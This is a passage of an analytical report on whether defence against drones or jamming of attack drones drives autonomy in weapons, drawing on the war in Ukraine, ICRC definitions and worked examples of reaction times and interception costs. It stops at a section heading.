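# Does counter-drone warfare drive weapon autonomy faster than anti-personnel use?

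## What autonomy in a weapon means and how to tell which use is ahead

Autonomy in a weapon is the part of an attack that software carries out without a person. Ships have carried guns that find and shoot down incoming missiles by themselves since about 1980. The war in Ukraine has shifted the debate to drones, which now fly in very large numbers and carry out a growing share of each attack themselves. Some think the pressure for autonomy comes mainly from defence, because drones arrive too fast or in too great a number for a human crew to handle and only a machine can stop them. Others point to radio interference, which cuts attack drones off from their pilots, or to a shortage of trained crews and competition between armies, which would push autonomy into every kind of weapon. The question is whether force against drones in flight (counter-drone use) drives autonomy faster than force aimed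 at people (anti-personnel use).

The answer affects what states should try to regulate. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, ban those whose workings and effects nobody can adequately predict or explain, and limit all the others. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025, reissued 2026) sets out its case for new rules. Armies could accept these rules fairly easily if autonomy develops in air defence and stays there. Accepting them would be much harder if the same software spreads to attack drones, or if attack drones need it anyway. On 21 November 2026, states meeting in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN forum for these talks, gave themselves until 2028 to work out a possible accord but did not commit to binding rules, as ABC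 News reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Activists there said drones that strike independently had been used in "some select instances" but not yet widely deployed.

### One engagement, step by step

In a night attack on a Ukrainian city, the attackers are Shahed-type drones, which are Iranian-designed, long-range drones that fly into their targets. Russia builds them under the name Geran. It attacked with 7,503 long-range drones in May 2026, about 242 a night, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (2026), a German political foundation. The defender's weapons include interceptor drones, which are cheap drones that destroy other drones in the air. Cost is a large part of their appeal. Komersant, in *Air defense effectiveness is declining*, put a Shahed at $20,000 and up, and a single missile for the Patriot air-defence system at as much as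 $4 million. Russia also has interceptors, including the hand-launched Sokol-I, which destroys its target by ramming it or setting off a warhead (Janes, 2026).

Shooting down one Shahed takes six steps:

1. Detect. A sensor such as a radar picks up something moving.
2. Identify. A person or a program works out what it is. This is harder than it sounds, since only 50 to 60% of the drones Russia sent in September 2025 were Shaheds, according to Ukrainian Air Force figures that the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung cited. Most of the rest were decoys, there to overload the defence.
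3. Select. Out of everything in the air, this particular drone becomes the target.
4. Approve. Someone with the authority to do so decides that the attack goes ahead.
5. Steer. The interceptor flies out to meet the drone and corrects its course as the drone moves.
6. Strike.

An army can automate any of these steps and leave the others to people. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the legal scholar Aurel Sari (2026) shows that the early steps can be divided into many smaller ones. In NATO doctrine, choosing a target involves a long series of filters, from first detection to a final check just before firing, and a machine could in principle take over each of them. The US military's Project Maven, for example, uses software to detect and classify objects in video and satellite images, and leaves the rest to human analysts. A missile that homes in on a radar its crew has already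 chosen automates the steering but none of the earlier steps.

Ukraine's newest interceptors are partly autonomous. In June 2026 Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, in *Next-generation interceptors*, described a system that crews had tested in combat in the Kharkiv region. The operator watches the tracks, selects a target and gives the command to engage. The system then flies to the target, recognises it, tracks it and strikes. The ministry said 95% of the cycle from launch to destruction was automated.

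The operator still performs steps 3 and 4, which take one click and determine what gets attacked, so the 95% figure is a poor guide to how much the machine decides. A much cruder weapon could automate less of the flight and still select all its own targets.

### Where the line falls

The ICRC defines autonomous weapon systems as those that "select and engage" (apply force to) targets "without human intervention". After a person switches the weapon on, it strikes when its sensor readings match a general target profile, such as the shape or radar signature of a type of vehicle. A weapon can meet this definition without using AI. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 has nearly the same definition, covering weapons that, "once activated", can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator (quoted in Congressional Research Service, 2026). States at the CCW still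 dispute the exact wording. This report uses "autonomous weapon system" to mean a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention.

Many of the drones described as autonomous in news reports fail this test. For example, the pilot of an FPV ("first-person view") drone, a small attack drone flown using the view from its camera, may mark a truck on the screen and let software keep the drone on target for the last stretch of the flight. This is called terminal guidance or last-mile guidance. According to the ICRC, "locking on" to a target that someone has already defined does not by itself make a weapon autonomous. The ICRC is concerned about autonomous weapons because the person who activates one cannot determine in advance who or what it will hit, or exactly when and where. The pilot who marked the truck largely knows these things. Sari reaches the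 same conclusion from the ordinary meaning of "select", which is to choose among alternatives, because a weapon with only one permitted target has no alternatives.

The line between homing on a chosen target and finding one is not firm. Some missiles lock on only after launch. As Sari points out, such a missile moves closer to finding its own target if the crew widens the area it may search and lets it attack any target of a given class. The same could be true of an interceptor, since identical hardware may be sent after the drone on a particular track or after any drone in a given area of sky. A video of the hit would look the same either way, which is a reason to be careful about using footage as evidence of autonomy.

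Landmines are also hard to classify. The ICRC counts them as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, but Sari does not, because a mine only reacts to whatever sets it off. If mines count, autonomous weapons targeted people long before anyone built an interceptor drone. The comparison from here on covers only drones and the weapons that shoot at them.

A second set of terms describes the human's role. With a human in the loop, a person approves each attack. The Kharkiv interceptor, for example, engages a target only after the operator has picked it and given the order. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The usual example is a ship's close-in gun such as the US Navy's Phalanx, which searches, tracks and fires on its own under a sailor's supervision. With a human out of the loop, no one can approve or stop an attack in time. Israel's Harpy,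 a munition that circles over an area looking for radars, compares the signals it picks up with a library of hostile ones and attacks any match without human approval.

These labels do not match the definition exactly. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) equates full autonomy with "out of the loop" and treats supervised weapons as a separate category. The ICRC counts supervised guns as autonomous weapon systems because they select and attack targets without waiting for a person. This report uses the term as the ICRC does.

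Whether a human is "on" or "out of" the loop also depends on how much time there is to intervene. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on autonomous weapons, classifies Phalanx as out of the loop because no human can keep up with it. The ICRC describes close-in guns of this kind as human-supervised. Both descriptions seem right, but for different moments. A sailor who notices a fault on a quiet watch can shut the gun down, but probably cannot when a missile is seconds away. A saturation attack, one with more weapons than the defender can handle at once, may therefore move a system from "on" to "out" without any change to its software.

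Human involvement depends on the radio link. Jamming is radio interference that cuts a drone's control link or its satellite navigation. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) notes that any arrangement in which a person must intervene continuously is vulnerable to jamming. This most obviously affects FPV drones, but it affects interceptors too. *One click from operator* (Euromaidan Press) reports that Russian manufacturers have begun to mount jammers on their attack drones to defeat Ukraine's cheaper interceptors.

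### Three uses, not two

The title question compares counter-drone use with anti-personnel use. It leaves out strikes on objects, meaning attacks on vehicles, equipment or buildings, whether or not people are inside or nearby. Such strikes make up a good deal of what attack drones do.

Ukraine publishes unusually detailed figures on drone hits. The table uses the video-confirmed hits for 2025 reported in the Ministry of Defence's *“Army of Drones Bonus” program delivers results*. The "Everything else" row and the percentages are calculated from those figures.

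| What Ukrainian drones hit in 2025 | Hits | Share of all hits |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel | nearly 240,000 | 29% |
| Light vehicles | 62,000 | 8% |
| Heavy vehicles | 29,000 | 4% |
| Strike and reconnaissance drones | 32,000 | 4% |
| Everything else | about 457,000 | 56% |
| All | 819,737 | |

People were the largest single category that the ministry named, but more than half of the hits fall outside the named categories. Most of these were presumably hits on objects, since the targets for 2026 in the ministry's *Defence Forces of Ukraine have struck more than 1 million enemy targets* (2026) include air-defence systems, jamming equipment, ground robots and command posts. By mid-July of that year, the ministry had counted over a million strikes and about 193,500 Russian soldiers killed or seriously wounded, which would bring the share for people down to under a fifth.

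There are several reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Units earn points for each confirmed hit and exchange them for equipment, so crews have a reason to pursue and film targets that earn points. The ministry gives 240,000 as both the number of strikes on personnel and the number of soldiers killed or critically wounded, though the two could differ. Counter-drone use is also larger than the table suggests, because the table counts only drones hit by other drones and leaves out those hit by guns and missiles. The figures include hits whether a pilot or a program steered the drone, so they show what drones are used for but not how autonomous they are.

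The law also treats the three uses differently. The autonomous weapons already in service mostly attack targets such as missiles, radars and warships, which the ICRC regards as military by nature, and a Shahed in flight is much like a missile. A truck or a house is a lawful target only if an army uses it or intends to use it for military purposes, and the signs of that depend on context, which a general target profile handles badly. People are even harder for a profile to handle, because a soldier who surrenders or falls wounded gains protection at once, possibly between launch and strike.

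A weapon is best classified by what it aims at. A drone that finds trucks by itself is for striking objects, even though drivers die in the trucks, while one that looks for human figures is anti-personnel. Counting the truck-finding drone as anti-personnel would make the targeting of people look further advanced than it is, and leaving it out would make counter-drone use seem to have no serious rival.

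### What "faster" could mean

One way to measure progress is to ask which of the six steps software performs, and another is to count the systems in the field. In May 2026 Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that the share of Shaheds brought down by interceptor drones had doubled in four months while deliveries of interceptors had grown 2.6 times, Ukrinform reported in *Shahed drone interception rate doubled over past four months*. That growth is rapid, but the totals count interceptors that pilots steer by hand the same as those that steer themselves.

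The third measure is what commanders and the law permit. This can be much less than the machine can do, and it can change suddenly. US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), but it puts them through an approval process. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) reports that a presidential memorandum in June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive behind that process within 90 days.

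On all of these measures, a use can be ahead without moving faster. Phalanx entered service in 1980, so automated defence against airborne targets had a head start of several decades. Counter-drone use could therefore lead today even if it has advanced more slowly than anti-personnel use over the past three years.

Which use is ahead can depend on the measure, as an invented example shows. An army owns 5,000 interceptor drones. An operator picks every target and software steers. Standing orders let crews engage any drone that enters a certain zone at night without calling headquarters. The same army owns 40 attack drones whose software can search a field, pick out a person and strike with no further input, but its commanders have forbidden that mode and require a pilot to confirm each attack. Anti-personnel use is ahead on the steps that software can perform, but far behind on numbers and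 also behind on permission. If the commanders lifted their ban, anti-personnel use would move ahead on permission immediately, even if the army built no new drones.

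## The case that defence against drones is the main pressure

Ukrainian officials argue for autonomy in air defence on the grounds that crews can no longer do some of the work by hand. Mykhailo Fedorov was defence minister until President Zelenskyy dismissed him in July 2026, as Livingstone reported in *Fedorov out as Ukraine’s defense minister in major government shake-up* (2026). When he announced the Kharkiv interceptor a month earlier, he said that such technologies make it possible "to respond faster to mass attacks", according to Euromaidan Press. Oleksiy Honcharuk, a former prime minister who chairs the expert council of the drone brigade Nemesis, goes further and expects walls of interceptor drones that launch automatically when a radar detects something, with no pilots involved. He told The Economist that "we are getting ready for it", in remarks that DroneXL relayed.

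The argument behind these statements is that defenders need automation because they do not choose when an attack begins, have little time to react once it does, and have fewer crews than there are drones to shoot down. It also holds that defenders can accept automation because a mistake usually destroys a machine rather than killing someone.

A drone crew hunting soldiers is under less pressure from time and numbers than a crew defending against drones. It decides when to fly, it can often wait for a clearer view, and a target it misses today may still be there tomorrow. Its mistakes, though, kill people. This contrast is the reason to think that defence pushes autonomy harder than anti-personnel use does. Neither Fedorov nor Honcharuk made this comparison in these remarks. They were talking about what air defence needs, and other uses could need autonomy just as much.

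### Seconds and kilometres

The time a defender has to respond is the distance at which someone notices the drone divided by its speed. The propeller-driven Geran-2 flies at up to about 185 km/h, while the jet-powered Geran-4 and Geran-5 reach 500 and 600 km/h, according to Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech*. If someone notices a drone 10 km away, the defender has about 195 seconds at 185 km/h but only about 65 seconds at 550 km/h.

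The table extends the calculation to 40 km and to a target 200 km inside the country. Defence Blog's *Ukraine crosses new line* puts Kharkiv roughly 40 km from the Russian border.

| Distance at which the defender notices the drone | At 185 km/h | At 350 km/h | At 550 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 195 seconds | 103 seconds | 65 seconds |
| 40 km | 13 minutes | 7 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 200 km | 65 minutes | 34 minutes | 22 minutes |

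Mobile fire groups, which drive around with machine guns and light missiles, would have "just seconds to detect, identify, aim, and fire" at a drone flying 400 to 450 km/h, according to an aviation expert cited by LB.ua (2025). *Ukraine’s new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* (Katola, 2026) reports that faster drones can cut the groups' reaction time from about a minute to as little as six seconds. Ten days earlier, UNN's *Реактивні БПЛА росіян роблять мобільні групи ППО України малоефективними* (2026) had attributed the same figures to The Times, so the two articles are probably repeating a single claim.

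Speed alone does not explain a drop from 60 seconds to 6, because a drone that flies three times as fast would still leave 20. A fixed delay could account for the rest. Suppose a crew has 81 seconds between the first warning and the moment the drone is out of range, and spends 21 of them finding it and swinging the gun round, which leaves 60 seconds to shoot. If the drone flies three times as fast, the crew has 27 seconds in all, and only 6 remain after the same 21 seconds of preparation. These numbers are invented to fit the claim, and the real cause may be different (jets also fly higher, for instance). But they show why saving a few seconds through automation could matter so much, since software that cut the preparation to 6 seconds would give the crew 21 seconds to shoot.

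Colonel Oleksandr Saienko, a former Ukrainian brigade commander, describes the same time pressure in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones*. He said a delay of several dozen seconds may make it impossible to intercept a target flying at 500 to 700 km/h. Radars have to detect targets sooner, command systems have to classify them automatically, and operators get less and less time "until automation becomes a requirement".

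### What early warning gives back

The 65-second figure applies to a single crew watching its own airspace. A radar network that detects a jet drone 200 km away gives more than twenty minutes' warning, which is plenty of time for a person to decide.

J drones also do not fly at top speed the whole way. They burn so much fuel at that speed that Russia often uses them against front-line cities a few hundred kilometres from the launch point, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *The jet threat* (2026). The newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor put the cruising speed of the Geran-3, an earlier jet model, at 300 to 350 km/h, with top speed reached only on the final stretch or near known air defences. Ukrainian military intelligence said by August 2026 that Russia had stopped building the Geran-3 in favour of faster models, so the middle column of the table may now be too generous. Still, defenders have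 much less time in Kharkiv than in a city far from the front.

Warning is also less reliable than the table assumes. Ukraine detects drones with acoustic sensors as well as radar. Vivdych's *Silent final approach may let Russian jet drones slip past some of* (2026) reports that the Institute for the Study of War, a US think tank, thinks some jet drones may get past some of the acoustic sensors by making their final approach silently. Many jet drones also carry radio-control equipment that lets an operator change the route during the flight, Ukrainska Pravda reports. A defender who has tracked a drone for half an hour may therefore still not know which city it will hit.

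Warning does not always help a crew stop a drone. ABC News' *Drones outpace Ukrainian defenses as manufacturers race to build new interceptors* (2026) describes a night with an air-defence unit outside Kyiv whose commander, Volodymyr Serdiuk, watches a tablet connected to a central radar system. A red marker appeared, and moments later the jet drone had passed the unit, too fast and too high for its heavy machine guns. Faster software would not have changed that, and it would not help an interceptor launched too late. The fastest Ukrainian interceptors typically reach 300 to 400 km/h, so they cannot catch a 550 km/h drone from behind.

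Countering jet drones therefore depends partly on building faster interceptors. Oleksii Kolesnyk, who runs the Ukrainian company Reactive Drones, told Euromaidan Press that for conventional air defence a jet drone is "simply another aerial target", much like a cruise missile, and that jet drones are difficult almost only for interceptor drones. Ukraine has offered grants of up to €150,000 each to developers of interceptors that reach at least 450 km/h, and its first jet-powered interceptor entered service in August 2026. RUSI's *Russia's New Cruise Missiles and the Rapid Iteration Trap* likewise stresses engineering capability that takes years to build.

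However, faster interceptors create their own need for software. An interceptor flying at 400 km/h and a drone flying at 550 km/h approach each other head-on at 950 km/h, or 264 metres a second. A pilot who first sees the drone on camera at 500 metres has under two seconds to correct the course, no matter how early the warning came.

### More drones than crews

A pilot who steers an interceptor by hand can chase only one drone at a time. Defence Blog calls this workload "a hard ceiling" on how many interceptions one operator can make in a mass attack. Russia plans its attacks to exceed that limit by sending dozens or hundreds of drones at once from several directions.

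An invented example shows how much automatic steering could change. A hundred drones reach a city over 20 minutes. The number of crews the city needs is the number of drones, times the operator's minutes per drone, divided by the minutes available:

- If each interception takes 8 minutes of an operator's time, the city needs 100 × 8 / 20 = 40 crews.
- If the operator only picks the target and software does the flying, at 30 seconds each, it needs 100 × 0.5 / 20 = 2.5, so 3 crews.

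The example assumes that drones arrive evenly, every crew can reach every drone, no interceptor misses, crews never pause, and enough interceptors are always ready. Real attacks break all of these assumptions. Misses do not change the comparison much. If half the interceptors miss and crews keep trying, the city needs 80 crews without automatic steering and 5 with it. The gap widens if all hundred drones arrive within five minutes, because a crew that needs eight minutes per drone can deal with only one. The city then needs a hundred crews, or ten with automatic steering.

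Just Security's *How Ukraine Became a Drone Superpower* provides the best real benchmark for manual interception. It reports that a two-person crew shot down 23 Shaheds in one engagement in March, a Ukrainian record. At eight minutes each, as in the example, that would take about three hours of continuous work. Ordinary crews presumably manage far fewer.

The evidence for the 30-second figure is weaker. razomua.media's *One Click—and the Drone Flies Itself* identifies MaXon Systems as the developer of the Kharkiv interceptor and reports the company's estimate that 20 to 25 of its systems could protect all of Kyiv. In principle, one operator can follow several targets at once, but the trials covered single targets, and nobody has publicly confirmed how the system performs when dozens of Shaheds arrive together.

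Russia has also had to launch fewer drones to get faster ones, because jets cost more and are harder to build. Total launches fell from nearly 7,500 in May 2026 to under 6,000 in June and under 5,000 in July, according to the Kyiv Independent. Jet attacks rose from 350 in June to about 2,800 in August, by UNN's figures, though Janes reported that propeller drones still outnumbered jets that month. Ukraine's defenders thus faced their largest attacks when most of the drones were slow, and smaller numbers as the drones became faster. The premises about time and numbers are both true of this war, but the two pressures have not peaked in the same month.

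### What a mistake costs

People find autonomous defence acceptable mainly because an interceptor that chases a decoy wastes about $2,500, whereas an attack drone that mistakes a farmer for a soldier kills the farmer. This argument appears in policy debates well outside Ukraine. In SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, described a military base where soldiers are asleep and a laser shoots down drones by itself, and asked "who could oppose" that. He made a similar case for missile defence in space, arguing that with 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, an autonomous counterattack would carry little risk because "you're just trying to hit something that's trying to get you".

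Michael was describing a dispute with Anthropic, an AI company that refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons. He says Anthropic offered exceptions for the missile and for a drone swarm, though the company disputes parts of his account of the talks. If he is right about the exceptions, even a company that objected to autonomous weapons in general was willing to treat defence against machines differently. PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that has campaigned against autonomous weapons, also says in *Increasing Complexity* (2023) that early systems of this kind, mainly air defence against incoming projectiles, raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns.

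The difference in cost affects how sure a defender has to be before firing. If a drone that gets through does $250,000 of damage (another invented figure), a $2,500 interceptor is worth launching whenever the chance that the object is a real attacker exceeds 1%. A rule this loose is easy to automate because applying it takes so little judgement.

The rule works only while no aircraft carrying people are in that part of the sky. Patriot batteries have shot down friendly aircraft, and one such error is worse than any number of wasted interceptors. Interceptors can also be used against more than drones. Ukraine's Defence Ministry says the country's new jet-powered interceptor can attack helicopters and ground targets too. Against those targets, it makes the same kinds of mistake as any other attack drone.

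Errors that do little harm are not unique to counter-drone use, either. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, a legal article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that when the target is equipment, such as a tank, an ammunition depot or a missile, telling lawful targets from unlawful ones is often "a simple object recognition exercise". Its example of an error is an anti-tank weapon attacking civilian construction vehicles, which is worse than hitting a decoy because someone may be driving. The fourth premise therefore distinguishes counter-drone use clearly from anti-personnel use, but less clearly from strikes on military objects.

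### Guns that already fire by themselves

The Phalanx gun, which ships have carried since 1980, automatically searches for missiles and aircraft, evaluates which are threats, tracks them, fires at them and checks whether it has destroyed them, according to the U.S. Navy. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last 3 km to the ship in ten seconds, so a crew that had to approve each burst would often be too late.

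RTX's *Last line of defense* describes the US Army's use of the same gun, Phalanx, on land against rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. The Army first used it this way in Iraq in the mid-2000s, and it performs the same functions on land as at sea. The current version, Block 1B, adds an infrared camera and control stations that let operators identify a target by sight before the gun fires. At sea, this version can also be used against helicopters and fast boats. Phalanx therefore gained a better way for a person to check the target as its targets came to include craft with people on board, which fits the idea that armies accept automatic fire most readily against machines.

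Active protection systems do a similar job for tanks. A radar on the tank detects an incoming rocket or missile, software works out whether it will hit, and a launcher destroys or deflects it just before impact. The Soviet Union put an early system of this kind on tanks in the 1980s, and Israel's Trophy has intercepted anti-tank weapons in combat since 2011. These systems have the least time of all to react. A rocket fired from 200 metres away at 250 metres a second arrives in 0.8 seconds, which is too fast for a person to approve the shot.

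These systems show that armies will let machines run the whole sequence, including target selection, when people are too slow. They are weaker evidence about drones because the time available to respond differs so much. A crew with ten seconds or less has no real choice about handing over control, while a crew with 65 seconds has some choice and one with three minutes has a good deal.

Defence may also have come first because it was easier to automate. *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (2022), by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, says that apart from landmines, autonomy in targeting began with objects at sea and in the air, which are generally less complex settings. A missile over open water is fast but easy to recognise. If ease mattered as much as urgency, better image recognition could let ground attack catch up without any new pressure from air defence.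 *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, covers robotic sentry guns alongside Phalanx and active protection systems, so defence against machines was not the only early use.

### Steering a weapon and choosing its target

A person picks the target for Fedorov's interceptor but not for Honcharuk's wall of drones. The pressure of time and numbers leads quite directly to systems like Fedorov's, because a pilot cannot correct a course in two seconds or fly ten interceptors at once, so software has to steer. Picking a target on a screen is much quicker than flying an interceptor to it. At 30 seconds per target, seven operators could have picked every target even if all of the about 242 drones of an average night in May 2026 had come over one city within 20 minutes.

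The better argument for automating selection is that the choices depend on one another. An operator facing a mixed attack has seconds to decide which weapon to use against which drone, while saving scarce missiles for the worst threats. Saienko told Euromaidan Press that the challenge now includes "assigning the target quickly enough". Seven operators working separately might send two interceptors after the same decoy and none after the Shahed behind it. Software with access to every track can avoid this without replacing the person, by proposing a plan for them to approve.

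When warning is very short, the time an operator takes to approve a launch can rule out a second attempt. If radar picks up a 550 km/h drone 10 km from a power station, and a 400 km/h interceptor launches from the station at once and flies straight at it, the two meet about 4.2 km out. If the operator takes 30 seconds to decide, they meet about 2.3 km out. If the interceptor then misses, the drone is 15 seconds from the station, which leaves no time for another 30-second decision. The operator could avoid this problem by ordering two interceptors with the first click, but that uses an extra interceptor. A defender with enough cheap interceptors can therefore keep a person in the loop even here, but one who is running out has more reason to let the machine launch by itself.

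Removing the human from the decision to attack may require very little new technology. Airbus' *Bird of Prey* (2026) describes an interceptor that attacks once the operator grants permission or, "depending on the chosen setup, does not intervene". During a heavy attack, an army with such a system could switch from requiring human approval (a human in the loop) to having, at most, human supervision (a human on the loop).

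## The case that jamming of attack drones is the main pressure

Pilots of attack drones have more time than air-defence crews, but they often lose contact with the drone before it reaches its target. Both armies in Ukraine jam the radio link, and a small drone that loses the link usually crashes or misses. On the rival view, jamming did more than the strain on air defence to bring autonomy software into cheap drones.

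The argument is that jamming pushes attack drones toward autonomy in stages. Jammers cut the pilot's link to the drone near the target, so the drone has to finish the attack alone. If the jamming starts further out, the drone also has to find its own way there. Once it can reach an area and strike without a pilot, letting it search for a target as well seems a small further change.

The order of events gives this view some support. Ships have had automatic guns for decades, but among cheap drones, attack drones seem to have had AI software before interceptors did. In November 2024 Kateryna Chernohorenko, then Ukraine's deputy defence minister, said that several dozen Ukrainian AI systems for getting drones through jamming were on the market and that the armed forces were buying them. She said interceptor drones also needed AI targeting, according to a Reuters story published in The Christian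 Science Monitor as *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*.

### How a drone loses its pilot

The pilot of an FPV drone depends on two radio signals, one carrying commands to the drone and one carrying the camera picture back. Many drones also use signals from navigation satellites. A jammer transmits on the same frequencies, so the receiver can no longer pick out the intended signal.

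In *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026), a Ukrainian officer with the call sign "Secret" compares jamming a drone's signal to disrupting a song. The simplest way is to play something else through a much bigger speaker. A cleverer way is to play a second rapper at the same speed as the first, so that the listener cannot follow either. His unit also practises spoofing, which means sending the drone false commands that appear to come from its operator.

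A jammer near the target has an advantage over the pilot because it is closer to the drone. In open air, radio signal strength falls with the square of the distance, so a drone 10 km from its pilot and 500 m from a jammer of equal power receives the jammer's signal 400 times more strongly. Hills and buildings weaken the pilot's signal further as the drone descends. Control therefore tends to fail in the last part of the flight, when the pilot needs it most. Jammers once protected only the most valuable equipment, but by late 2024 soldiers had them in trenches and on ordinary vehicles, Reuters reported.

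Drones also lose their links for reasons other than jamming. The Hornet, an attack drone made by the US company Perennial Autonomy, connects to its operator through a Starlink satellite terminal. It can lose the signal when it dives steeply, Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider (cited in 24 Kanal, 2026). Software that finishes the attack would be useful on such a drone even if Russia had no jammers.

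### Twenty seconds without a pilot

In rough terms, terminal guidance software stores what an object looks like when the pilot marks it on the screen. It then searches each new camera frame for the same pattern and steers to keep it in the right part of the picture. It repeats this many times a second until impact and needs no radio to do so.

Russian forces intercepted the video feed of one Ukrainian drone that worked this way. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes the recording. The signal drops out several times early in the flight, and then a menu shows that the drone is waiting for the pilot to confirm a target. Six seconds later the on-screen message has changed from "Aim" to "Attacking", and the drone flies to the target by itself. The system could not pick out a vehicle's weak point, which a good pilot would try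 to hit.

An FPV drone that flies at 25 metres a second (90 km/h) and loses its link 500 m from a truck must fly the last 20 seconds without a pilot. In that time, a side wind that pushes it off course at 3 metres a second would carry it 60 m wide, and a truck moving at 10 metres a second would be 200 m from where the pilot last saw it. Without software that keeps correcting its course, the drone has almost no chance of hitting the truck.

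| Distance from the target when the link fails | Time without a pilot at 25 m/s | How far the truck moves meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 4 seconds | 40 m |
| 500 m | 20 seconds | 200 m |
| 2 km | 80 seconds | 800 m |
| 10 km | nearly 7 minutes | 4 km |

Terminal guidance can help only if the pilot marks the truck before the link fails, which requires a camera good enough to show it. One Ukrainian developer said in May 2025 that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 m, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). The 20-second case was therefore probably too hard for many small drones at the time. In the last two rows of the table, a small drone's pilot is unlikely to have seen the truck at all, so the software would have no target to track.

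### Finding the way without satellites

A drone that loses its link several kilometres out first has to get to the right place. It would normally use satellite navigation, but jammers can block that too. Instead, it can navigate by comparing the ground with stored satellite images of its route. Its camera photographs the terrain below, and software finds where the photograph fits in those images.

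Each match corrects errors that have built up since the last one. A drone that estimates its position only from its speed and heading will be a kilometre out after 100 km if it misjudges its speed by 1%. Matching presumably works less well over water, snow or cloud, where the camera has little to compare.

Both sides use image-based navigation. 24 Kanal reports that some Ukrainian drones use it to follow a set route when Russia jams satellite signals. Russia has given Geran drones a version based on Google map imagery, according to Murdoch (2026), in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*.

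With this kind of autonomy, planners still choose the target before launch. A drone that uses images of the ground to reach a power station's coordinates is attacking a preselected target, as a cruise missile does. Something similar seems to have happened in June 2025, when Ukraine smuggled drones in trucks to the edge of Russian air bases. According to Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*, Ukraine said the drones used AI to find and strike aircraft after losing signal. 24 Kanal reported that they followed a programmed route and hit targets designated in advance, so the AI may only have located aircraft that planners had already picked.

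### From finishing alone to searching alone

Image-based navigation is enough for a stationary target, but not for a truck that has driven 4 km since it was last seen. The drone arrives in an area where several vehicles may be moving, with no pilot to pick one, so it must either abort the attack or use software to choose a target. This is how jamming could lead from terminal guidance to an autonomous weapon system.

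Searching for a target is much harder for software than holding one. Instead of following a patch of the picture that a person has marked, it has to recognise trucks in general, from any angle, and tell the enemy's from everyone else's. Some systems already have part of this ability. TechCentral.ie's *Ukrainian drone pilots use AI to bypass Russian signal jamming* (2025) describes one trained to recognise different types of object, which helped a pilot hit a tank 20 km away. The pilot still chose the target, but said the strike would have been impossible without AI.

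Armies may also not want full autonomy. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* ("Jamming forces AI drones into use in Ukraine"), reports that people still fly the drones by hand until the last stretch, and that full autonomy may be technically possible but is hardly desirable militarily. Some drones have reportedly chosen their own targets, including in a test where ten drones searched and struck without human control (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Those drones cut their own communications link, so jamming did not make their autonomy necessary, at least not directly.

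### How many drones jamming stops

The best-known figures on losses date from 2023, when the British think tank RUSI estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month and named Russian electronic warfare as a leading cause, Forces News reported. RUSI counted roughly one major jamming system for every 10 km of front. The loss estimate covers all causes, so it does not show how many drones jamming alone brought down.

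A Ukrainian official told Reuters in July 2024 that most FPV units were hitting their targets only 30 to 50% of the time, with rates as low as 10% for new pilots, and that jamming was the main problem. The official predicted that AI could raise the hit rate to around 80%.

The 80% hit rate was a forecast made before large-scale use, but if it was right, it would explain why armies wanted the software so much. A unit uses 2.5 drones per hit at a 40% hit rate and 1.25 at 80%. With that improvement, a guidance module would pay for itself if it cost less than the drone carrying it, even before counting the crew's time. It would be worth far more for a new pilot with a 10% hit rate, who needs ten drones per hit.

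By November 2024, NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian maker of terminal-guidance software, had sold over 15,000 units and delivered over 10,000. Ukraine said it could make 4 million drones a year, so the company's total sales would have equipped about 0.4% of a year's output. Several dozen other products were on the market, but the technology was clearly not yet standard.

AI targeting has since spread considerably. Axe (2026) reports in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that Ukraine put it on FPV drones on a large scale from 2025 and on longer-range "middle-strike" drones from 2026. He thinks it has largely solved the jamming problem. Zhluktenko said that a considerable share of modern Ukrainian drones can lock on to a target. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* reports that some of the systems are each used in thousands of drones. These are descriptions of scale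 rather than counts, and there seems to be no public sales total for 2026 to compare with NORDA's.

NORDA's chief operating officer, Dmytro Vovchuk, said that customers using its software had definitely destroyed three tanks and had also hit supply targets and field headquarters. The software made it worthwhile to strike targets protected by jammers. Since armies gave jammers to valuable equipment first, jamming probably created pressure for autonomy first in strikes on objects. Soldiers on foot were often easier to reach with drones controlled by ordinary radio.

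### Other ways to keep the pilot

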